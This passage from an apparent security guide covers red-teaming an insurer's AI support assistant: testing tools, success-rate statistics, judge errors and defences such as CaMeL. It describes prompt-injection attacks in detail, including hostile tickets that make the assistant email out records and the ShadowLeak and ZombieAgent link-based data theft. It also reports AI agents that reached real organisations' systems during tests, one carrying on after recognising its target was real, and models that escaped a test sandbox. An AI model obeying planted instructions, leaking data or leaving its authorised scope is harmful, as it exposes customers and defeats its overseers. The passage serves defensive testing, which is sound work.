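| Fixed attack library | Sends a stored list of known attacks | Weaknesses specific to the insurer, and attacks newer than the list |
| Attack-generating model | Writes new attacks and rewrites those that fail | Approaches far from its starting examples |
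| Autonomous testing agent | Chooses its own steps, runs security tools and reports what it finds | Flaws that are visible only on a graphical screen, and errors in its own findings |

A fixed library is cheap, and because it sends the same attacks each time, the insurer can compare this month's results with last month's. But its coverage is uneven. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tried six fixed templates on an agent doing simulated office work. One template succeeded in 50% of the messaging tests and none of the banking tests. The best template averaged a 21.3% success rate over four kinds of work, while three attack-generating methods averaged 16.6%, 34.9% and 41.8%. A generating model can therefore do worse than a good template. The 41.8% came from Zhu and Yang's own method, and the target was a small model that completed only 30.8% of its ordinary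 tasks.

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems that each guard a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones.

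Those figures don't isolate the effect of automation. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a script may have been better attackers to begin with. The researchers also sorted sessions partly by volume, at first labelling any with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the gap in attempts partly reflects that rule. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, and automated ones took 11.6. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve in a few minutes.

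Two sessions show the difference between automated and human attackers more clearly than the averages do. In one, a chatbot could read a database containing a forbidden table, and an automated attacker got the table's contents on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In the other, a person obtained a secret in 12 messages by presenting the request as a guessing game. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the most capable models attack about as well as experienced people, but adds that automated methods don't naturally arrive at some human discoveries, such as spreading an attack over several messages. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 defences they tested, point out that human testers also vary in skill.

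The most realistic trial of autonomous agents has been on conventional systems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. One version of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and cost $59 an hour. The abstract also gives a cost of $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but that figure is for a different version, which came seventh with only 6 valid findings out of 11. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals therefore cost about as much as a professional, not counting the staff who supervised it.

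ARTEMIS falsely reported one successful login because it took the server's "OK" as acceptance when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through a graphical screen, but it broke into an old server that they had abandoned when their browsers wouldn't load the page. Participants had only about ten hours of active testing, and the university's IT staff allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. The network also wasn't an LLM service, so the trial is more relevant to the insurer's servers and passwords than to its assistant.

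The insurer could run a fixed library of attacks every night and hire people for a few days to find attacks suited to insurance. A model could then produce hundreds of variations on whatever the people found. An agent could examine the staging servers, as long as a person reproduces each finding before anyone acts on it.

### PyRIT, garak and promptfoo

Three open-source tools automate much of this work with versions of the same loop. Each tool sends an attack to the target, and a judge checks whether it succeeded. If the attack failed, the tool may revise it and try again. The judge can be a simple search for a canary's telephone number or a second language model that evaluates the answer.

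Suppose the goal is to get an invented customer's telephone number through the insurer's chat window. The tool prompts an attacking model for an opening message and sends it to the assistant, which refuses. The judge finds no number, and the tool passes the refusal back to the attacking model, which writes a different message. The loop ends when the number appears or the tool reaches its limit, perhaps 50 messages.

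Microsoft's PyRIT offers the most control over this loop. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRIT's main parts as sets of prompts, converters that rewrite or encode a prompt, automated attack strategies and scorers. Some strategies develop an attack over several conversation turns. Testers can add their own connection to a target, which the insurer would need because its assistant has its own website and login.

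Nvidia maintains garak, which works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. Its probes send prepared attacks, usually several times each. Its detectors check the answers, and garak reports a failure rate for each probe. Most probes don't revise their attacks after a refusal. That makes garak convenient for finding well-known weaknesses and for comparing two versions of a model, but a good result is little evidence that a system can resist an attacker who adapts.

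Promptfoo generates test cases from a description of the application, sends them to the application and grades the answers against rules or with another model. The tester can save the cases and run them again after a change. If the description omits the insurer's email tool, though, the generated attacks may never try to use it.

Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was buying the company behind promptfoo, which Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded in 2024. The project's repository now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. OpenAI has said it will keep developing the open-source version while also building it into Frontier, its platform for company agents.

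OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo gives it a commercial interest in the results whenever someone uses the tool to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. Anyone can inspect the open code for bias, but few customers will. An insurer choosing between suppliers could run a sample of the same attacks through PyRIT or garak to see whether the ranking changes.

All three tools can send the assistant's answers to an outside model for judging. If an attack succeeds, the answer may contain a customer's record, and sending it to the outside model would leak that record. Testers should find out where the judging model runs before they start.

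### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI red team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. The team describes each attack by five elements: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the insurer's case, the system could be the support assistant, the actor a fraudster, and the technique hiding instructions in a ticket. The weaknesses would be a model that follows those instructions and an email tool that accepts any address, and the impact would be a stolen record.

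Microsoft's testers start with the impact they want to prevent and work back to the ways someone could cause it, which keeps them from collecting attacks that harm nobody. Their plans also allow for users who aren't malicious. A customer who asks an ordinary question and is shown someone else's claim has caused the same disclosure as a thief, and a test plan with only hostile messages could miss this.

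The team found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's weights, and sometimes better. Its most effective attacks tended to combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one operation, testers used prompt injection to discover the product's internal functions, got the model to write a program that called them, and ran the program to extract private user data. In another, an outdated video component could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

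Some leaks don't depend on how a model responds to attacks. The Microsoft paper cites research by Weiss and colleagues showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of their tokens, which the encryption didn't hide. Prompting the models would not have revealed the problem, and the remedy was to transmit the answers more securely.

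Bullwinkel and colleagues also conclude that testers must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and may reveal any private information in that input. The insurer's team made much the same assumption when it worked out which records the assistant could reach.

The paper records Microsoft's experience testing its own products, and the insurer can't use it to estimate how likely a leak is. It gives no success rates, doesn't count the products that exposed private data, and doesn't compare the team's methods with any others on the same targets. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish. Of the five detailed case studies, only the one on the video component involves a conventional security flaw, and the paper describes the attack that extracted user data in just a few lines. The operations ended before many of the agent attacks described earlier became public.

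### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal:

*attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts*

The insurer's hostile ticket caused a record to be sent out in 12 of 200 conversations, a rate of 6%. Many published rates instead measure the share of goals that researchers achieved at least once, however many attempts each took, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The two measures can differ widely. On Crucible, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

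Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how this misleads. A study reported success rates of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but it counted the best of 392 answers to each harmful request for the new attack and only one answer for the older attack. With 392 independent attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unchanged harmful requests to an old Llama model, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 special attack methods on that model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but repetition may explain much of the special method's apparent power.

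Two success rates are comparable only if the tests behind them agree on at least five points:

- The goal has to be the same. Getting the assistant to confirm that someone is a customer is easier than getting a claim file.
- Both tests need the same number of attempts per goal and the same rule for counting them.
- The attackers need equal knowledge. Someone who has read the fixed instructions will probably do better than someone who hasn't.
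- The model version and its settings have to match. More randomness can leave the average rate unchanged but make at least one success in 50 attempts much more likely.
- The same filters, permissions and tools have to be active.

The attacks should also suit the application. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, say that testing a banking chatbot with questions unrelated to finance, for example, could produce a misleading rate. They add that a rate measured in one session may not recur in the next.

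A low rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out an attack. The smallest model that Zhu and Yang tested completed only 0.1% of the attacker's tasks, but it also completed only 10.2% of the user's. If the insurer reported only the first figure, an incompetent assistant would look secure. The rate could rise sharply when the company bought a better model.

### What 200 attempts and 300 failures mean

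Over 200 independent attempts, an attack with a 1% chance of success works at least once with probability:

*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%*

A supplier could truthfully say that its assistant resists 99% of attacks, even if almost anyone who kept trying for an afternoon could extract a record. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to about 18%. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore reduce the risk as much as using a better model.

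The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. Suppose 300 independent runs produce no success. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for a test with no successes is:

*highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs*

The insurer would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to 0.1%. Small improvements also take many runs to confirm. If the hostile ticket succeeded 12 times in 200 before a change and 5 times in 200 after it, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

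Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The insurer may lock the account after 20 unusual questions, which lowers that chance. Within one conversation, every earlier message stays in the context and can affect the next answer.

Attempts with the same wording also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one hostile ticket in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen ticket 200 times has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who writes 200 different tickets has an 87% chance.

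This affects how the insurer should divide its 300 runs. If it repeats a single ticket 300 times without a success, it has learned a lot about that ticket but very little about others a fraudster might write. If it runs 30 tickets ten times each, what it learns depends on how much the results vary between repeats of the same ticket. At worst, each ticket either always works or never does, so the team has only 30 observations and the limit on the share of working tickets is nearly 10%. The report should therefore give the number of different attacks as well as the total number of runs.

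### When the judge is wrong

These calculations assume that the testers know which attempts succeeded. Suppose the insurer runs 10,000 attacks, 50 of which leak a record. A judging model detects 90% of real leaks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless answers:

| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No leak | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
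| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms, about 18%, are real. The judge classifies nearly 98% of the answers correctly, but harmless answers so outnumber harmful ones that most of its alarms are false.

The error also distorts the success rate, as a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows:

*measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)*

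The insurer would measure a leak rate of 2.44% when the true rate is 0.5%. If its developers then fixed every leak, the judge would still raise about 200 false alarms in the next 10,000 runs, and the managers might conclude that an expensive repair had achieved almost nothing.

In principle, the team can rearrange the formula to calculate the true rate from the measured one. But the answer is very sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the team believed the false-alarm rate was 2.2% instead of 2%, it would estimate 27 leaks instead of 50.

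A judge may also make different mistakes on different models, which can distort comparisons between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. If the insurer changes its model, it should have people check a new sample of the judge's decisions before comparing the results.

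People can review all 244 alarms in a day or two, but the five missed leaks are among the 9,756 answers that raised no alarm. A random check of 500 of those answers would have less than a one in four chance of including any of the missed leaks.

Canaries and tool logs avoid most of these errors because they show what the assistant disclosed or did, without the need for a model to interpret the answer. An answer can leak data while appearing to refuse. In the successful attack on Crucible's database chatbot, the model said it could not permit the request and then listed the contents of the forbidden table. A judge that looked for refusals would have recorded a successful defence. Crucible avoided this error by checking for a cryptographically signed token that users could obtain only by solving the challenge.

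A judging model also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so hidden instructions could mislead it just as they could mislead the assistant. It is still useful where logs can't show whether an attack worked, as with false advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models judged simple cases well but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so the insurer would want a claims handler to review specialised answers. In their study of defences, Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

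### How serious a finding is

A success rate says nothing about how much damage each success does. A general severity score such as CVSS helps, but it doesn't count the records that one particular company keeps behind a flaw. The insurer can assess each finding by the records an attacker could reach, the effort required, how long the effect lasts and how likely staff are to notice:

| Invented finding | Records reachable | Attacker's effort | Persistence | Chance of detection |
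|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool accepts any customer number | 200,000 | A customer login and a short script | Until developers add a check | High, if someone monitors lookups per login |
| A hostile ticket emails out records | One for each conversation it affects | A few minutes on a public form | Until someone deletes the ticket and its copies | Low, because each step looks normal |
| The model repeats memorised claim references | Dozens | Thousands of prompts | Until the insurer replaces or retrains the model | Moderate, if someone monitors heavy use |

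The lookup flaw comes first because a script making ten requests a second could copy all 200,000 records in under six hours, so even good monitoring might detect the theft too late. The hostile ticket is slower but could do harm for longer. If 500 customers a month ask about burst pipes and the attack works 6% of the time, the attacker receives about 30 records a month until someone notices.

Adding up points for the four factors can give absurd results. An assistant that writes rude poems on request is easy to exploit, will keep doing so until someone changes the system, and sets off no alarm, so this finding could score highly even though it exposes no customer records. The team should first check which records each finding exposes, then use the other three factors to rank those that expose any. It also needs room for judgement, because exposing the address of one customer in hiding can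 matter more than exposing a thousand other addresses.

Scores designed for other purposes can mislead too. Lin and colleagues gave 8 points for a critical vulnerability, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. They added points for technical difficulty because they wanted to measure the testers' skill. On severity alone, the professionals who came first and fourth would have swapped places. For the insurer, difficulty should lower the score, because a flaw that anyone can exploit is more urgent than one that takes an expert.

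### Automated testers that leave the scope

An automated tester can also cause a breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

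A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the test environment left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped when it realised. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest incidents dated to April, about three months before the review found them.

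Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a rehearsal of a few hundred runs would probably not have produced one. The six weren't independent, since four came from the same test, in which the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. The insurer can avoid that mistake by giving its invented companies addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real organisation can own one.

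Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The insurer should write such instructions, but it must also block the agent's network access, since a prompt can't enforce a boundary. Before each series of tests, someone should test whether any machine the agent can use can reach an outside server that the testers own. If one can, the testers should not start the agent.

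Isolation can fail even without a configuration mistake. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Someone therefore has to watch the agent while it works. In the university trial, a researcher followed every agent session and the IT staff monitored the network. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The insurer should test all three methods on a harmless program before the first run.

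## Turning findings into protection

Some of the insurer's findings are quick to repair. If the lookup tool accepts any customer number, a developer adds the missing check and the testers send the same request again. The hostile ticket takes more work. In 12 of 200 conversations, it made the assistant email a stranger the record of a customer asking about a burst pipe, which required several faults to coincide.

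### From a stolen record to its causes

A developer who didn't write the attack should first reproduce it from the testers' report, so the report needs the exact ticket, the customer's question, the model version, the fixed instructions, the tool settings and the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds 6% of the time, there is a 29% chance that 20 attempts all fail, and a developer who stopped there might dismiss the finding as a mistake.

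The team then looks for causes by testing one part at a time:

- It sends the email tool a request with an outside address, bypassing the model. The tool accepts it, so nothing limits where the assistant can send email.
- It searches the index as a customer who has no connection with the ticket. The ticket appears, so the index ignores the permissions on tickets.
- It puts the same instructions in the ticket in ordinary black text. The model still follows them, so hiding the text only kept staff from noticing.

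Repairing the index would keep the ticket out of other customers' conversations. But a claims handler is allowed to read new tickets, and if she asks the assistant to summarise this one, the assistant could email out any of her 150 cases. Repairing the email tool would stop that, but instructions in the ticket could still get the assistant to write an image address that contains the record. The insurer needs both repairs, and it also has to decide how much effort to put into the model.

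### What each repair can guarantee

| Repair | What it guarantees if it works as designed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in tickets | Nothing | The model follows the ticket anyway |
| Filter out text that looks like an attack | Nothing beyond the patterns it recognises | The attacker rewords the ticket |
| Train the model to resist injection | Nothing, though attacks may succeed less often | A new kind of attack works, or the model follows honest requests less well |
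| Narrow the assistant's permissions | It can't read records outside the limit | It leaks a record inside the limit |
| Send email only to the address on the customer's file | No email goes to any other address | Data leaves by another channel, or the attacker changes the address on file |
| Ask a person to approve each email | No email goes out until someone agrees | A tired or hurried person agrees |
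| Keep ticket text away from decisions about tools | A ticket can't add an action to the assistant's plan | The ticket puts false information in the answer |

Instructions, filters and training can reduce the number of successful attacks, but scores on fixed sets of attacks often exaggerate the benefit. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks. A language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text, much as in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but it receives only the success rate of each version and has no access to the inner workings of the agent or the defence. A fraudster could get similar feedback by counting the records that arrive in his mailbox.

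The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Four other defences also kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on the same agent. Of those four, only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, did the same against adaptive attacks.

Training can also make a model less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025) left one such method, SecAlign, out of its comparison because the trained models performed poorly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, even when not under attack. *PromptArmor* proposes a rival defence, so the insurer should test a trained model on its own customers' requests before ruling it out.

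Human approval provides less protection than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. A customer reading a draft email would probably notice an unfamiliar address, but would be less likely to notice it if the assistant read the draft aloud over the telephone.

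### CaMeL and the cost of separation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend limiting what an agent can do so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any harmful action. One of the strictest designs of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts, which at the insurer would work like this:

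1. A customer asks for an email explaining why her claim is late. A planning model sees her request but no tickets, and writes a short program: look up her claim, find similar tickets, summarise them, and email the result to the address on her file.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the tickets and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
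4. Before each tool call, the software checks the data against a policy, for example that an email address must come from the customer database.

The hostile ticket can still fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. If it returns the fraudster's address, the software has a record that the address came from a ticket and blocks its use. The protection depends on the policy, which a person has to write. If the insurer's developers forget to include image addresses in it, CaMeL won't protect that channel.

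According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable" task performance. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, however, so this result doesn't show how well CaMeL would work against attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues found that some defences, especially those that constrain what an agent may do, still protected against adaptive attacks. But most of the defences they tested were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. The insurer would have to measure that loss of usefulness on its own customers' requests.

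Some loss is probably unavoidable with CaMeL, because the planning model has to choose its actions before anything reads the tickets. This works for "email me my claim" but not for "do whatever my builder's letter asks". Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests like the second, where the user lets the document decide the action. An agent can't easily tell a hostile instruction from a legitimate one if its user has told it to follow instructions in the text.

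CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. A planted ticket claiming that the insurer never asks for receipts could likewise mislead a customer without breaking any rule about tool use.

The insurer may not need a design as complex as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another design, in which a separate model reads each document on its own and can return only an answer in a fixed format. At the insurer, that model could choose one reason for delay from a list of 20, such as "waiting for a plumber's report", and the assistant would never see the ticket. At most, a hostile ticket could then make the model choose the wrong reason. The assistant would lose the details that make an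 old case helpful, but staff could write up the most useful cases for it.

They also discuss a customer-service chatbot much like the insurer's and judge the risk from the documents it searches to be low. That judgement assumes employees wrote those documents. It doesn't apply to the insurer, whose assistant searches text that anyone can submit.

### The NCSC's design advice

David C recommends the work on CaMeL and the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues to designers, and also passes on a simpler rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who files a ticket can't look up customers or send email from the insurer's address, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either after reading the ticket.

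This rule, applied strictly, would stop the assistant from emailing a customer her own claim after it had looked at similar cases. The insurer could have the assistant finish the lookup and the email first, then search the tickets in a new context without her record or any tools. Testers can check this by planting a ticket with instructions to call each tool in turn and confirming from the logs that none is available.

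Marking text from outside sources, even with simple tags, can make prompt injection harder, but David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" it. A named manager at the insurer has to accept the risk that remains after the repairs.

### Guardrail products on financial questions

Many companies buy a guardrail, a separate model or set of rules that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI system. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, mostly at Bloomberg, tested four guardrails. They used 10,400 inputs and 7,340 answers from four red-team events in which people attacked systems that answer financial questions. At least three trained people labelled most of the examples as safe or unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions to measure false alarms.

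| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs detected | Unsafe answers detected | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma with the financial risks added to its instructions | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

With their usual settings, the guardrails rarely interfered with honest users but missed most of what they were supposed to detect. Adding descriptions of the financial risks raised ShieldGemma's detection rate, but also made it flag about a third of ordinary questions, which is too many for an insurer's support desk.

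The rates are low partly because the products' developers had trained them on general lists of harms, such as violence and sexual content, which left out several of the study's financial risks. The products also did badly on the categories that matter most to the insurer. With the usual settings, they flagged 1% to 14% of inputs involving confidential information and 4% to 17% of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 41% of inputs involving personal details, while the other three products flagged 6% or less.

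A supplier's own test scores were a poor guide to a product's performance, even on the harms it was built to detect. Llama Guard 3's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. The model scored 0.34 on the violent, criminal and similar content in the financial data. Gehrmann and colleagues defined that category slightly differently from the developers but don't think this explains most of the drop.

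The results are from 2025, and newer versions may do better. The study also left out Prompt Guard, a dedicated injection detector from the developers of Llama Guard, and it covered capital markets, not insurance. The insurer can repeat the experiment with little effort because it already has a set of hostile tickets and can collect several hundred ordinary questions from its staff.

### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the limits of a replay

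The insurer restricts the email tool to the address on the customer's file, enforces permissions in the index and blocks images from outside servers. The testers refile the old ticket and hold another 200 conversations. If nothing arrives in their mailbox, they check the logs to find out why. A refusal by the email tool shows that the new restriction worked. If the ticket never reached the model, the run tested the index but not the email tool, so they also need to try the ticket from a claims handler's account.

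Replaying the old attack isn't enough to show that a repair works. The first Salesforce repair passed that test, but SalesBleed later got round it. OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak, in which researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email. When ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read the victim's Gmail inbox, it added private data to the end of a web address and opened that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company couldn't see it on its own network.

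OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open a link only exactly as given. If Radware had replayed ShadowLeak, the attack would have failed every time.

Radware's Zvika Babo then got round the rule with an attack he called ZombieAgent. His email contained a ready-made link for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the right links one after another, without changing any of them, and numbered versions of the links let the attacker put the characters in order. An eight-digit policy number would take eight visits. OpenAI's rule covered only stolen data that appeared in an address ChatGPT wrote, but the choice of which address to open can also carry data.

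Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. He also demonstrated a persistent version of the attack that leaked the user's later conversations, so a full repair has to remove what the attack left behind as well as close the channel that leaked the data.

Testers attack a repair by writing down the conditions it depends on and trying to break each one. The insurer's email restriction depends on the address on file belonging to the customer, so they again try to change that address through the chat. It also depends on the tool checking every recipient, so they put an outside address in the copy field. They also try an address that differs from the real one by a single character, and a reply to an old message that included a stranger. The person who designed the repair should explain it to the testers but shouldn't be the only one to test it, because they would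 already have closed any way round it that they had thought of.

### Regression tests and detection rules

A successful attack is worth keeping as a regression test after the repair. The insurer saves the hostile ticket with everything needed to run it again, and records two results. The first is whether any record reaches the testers' mailbox, and even one fails the test. The second is how often the model calls the email tool to send the forbidden email, which it did in 12 of the 80 conversations where it read the ticket. If a new model does so in 30 of 80, the email tool still protects the customers, but the insurer should know that it now depends on that tool more than before.

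The insurer can change the assistant's behaviour without touching its own code. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists new model versions, edited prompts, changes to retrieval and new documents among the causes, and recommends regression tests for that reason. But each kind of change can also make an old test misleading:

- After a change of model, the old success rate no longer applies. The team has to rerun the text attacks, including those that failed before, because the new model may respond to different wording.
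- After an edit to the fixed instructions, the team reruns the attacks even if the edit only made the tone friendlier. It may have removed a sentence that discouraged the model from obeying tickets.
- If the insurer adds a tool that sends text messages, the saved ticket still asks only for an email. Someone has to write a version that asks for a text message.
- As the archive grows, newer tickets may push the hostile one out of the search results. The test then passes because the model never saw the attack, so it should fail automatically if the ticket doesn't enter the context.

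The same ticket can also supply a detection rule. The rule should raise an alarm when the email tool refuses an address that also appears in a retrieved ticket, because an alarm on every refused address would go off when a customer asks the assistant to copy in her husband. An attacker could evade this rule by disguising the address, so a second rule could flag cases where several customers' conversations retrieve the same ticket and then end in refused emails.

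These alarms are useful even though the tool has already blocked the email. David C points out that attackers will probably need to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. He suggests logging tool use and perhaps everything that enters and leaves the model. The insurer would have to protect these logs as carefully as the database.

Testers can check the rules by planting the ticket in staging without telling the staff who monitor the alarms. They record how long the staff take to notice the ticket, remove it and look for others from the same sender. They also run a few hundred ordinary conversations to check for false alarms, since staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every day for no reason.

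### The charge of security theatre

Critics doubt that much AI red teaming leads to repairs like these. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises that tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic or took place at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises had different goals, methods and kinds of tester. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. All six found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. Companies had no standard way of reporting improvements, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had addressed the problems.

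Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. Yet in all six cases they examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on what companies had published by early 2024, and companies may have done more in private.

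*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises testers for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the organisations and software around them. It calls for red teams to question a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all. At the insurer, a red team could have asked why a support assistant needs to send email. If customers could download their claims from the portal, the company could remove the email tool instead of defending it.

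More recent evidence supports part of this criticism. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of test attacks. They found that these practitioners' ideas about risk lead them to overlook who is using a system, the setting and the kind of conversation. A ready-made collection is therefore unlikely to include a question about the address of a customer who has left a violent partner.

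The criticism that AI red teaming is security theatre applies less to tests for data leaks than to much other red teaming. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as revealing private information. Testers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is offensive, but not about whether an invented customer's record arrived in their mailbox.

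Tests can still provide useful evidence if a company states what they covered, publishes their limits and tracks the repairs. A customer learns almost nothing from "We regularly red-team our assistant." The insurer could instead report that one ticket extracted records in 12 of 200 conversations before a repair and in none of 200 afterwards. It could add that testers tried five ways to get around the repair and that nobody tested the telephone service. A critic can check those claims and point out what is missing. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise covers much of this, including how the company will check that a repair works.

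Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company needn't repair every flaw, but they say red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the company tracks findings, ranks them by risk and verifies the fixes. The insurer could record the date of each finding, the person responsible, the decision to repair or accept it, and the result of the retest. After a year it would know what share of the flaws it had repaired, how long the repairs took and how many had come back.

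It is harder to establish whether all this work prevents breaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues answer sceptics with Microsoft's experience, which shows that testers find real flaws but doesn't show how many thefts the repairs prevented. Comparing companies that test with companies that don't could mislead. Companies that test may also have better security staff, which would make testing look more effective than it is. But testing could look less effective than it is if those companies also keep better logs and so discover thefts that others miss.

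## What laws and regulators require

Many companies must test their security even if no one can show how many thefts the tests prevent. Some laws only require a company to check that its protection of personal data works. Rules for finance and card payments require penetration tests, and a few recent texts list attacks on AI. The insurer's duties depend on where it does business. In this example, it has its head office in the EU and is also licensed to sell policies in New York.

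### The GDPR's general duty

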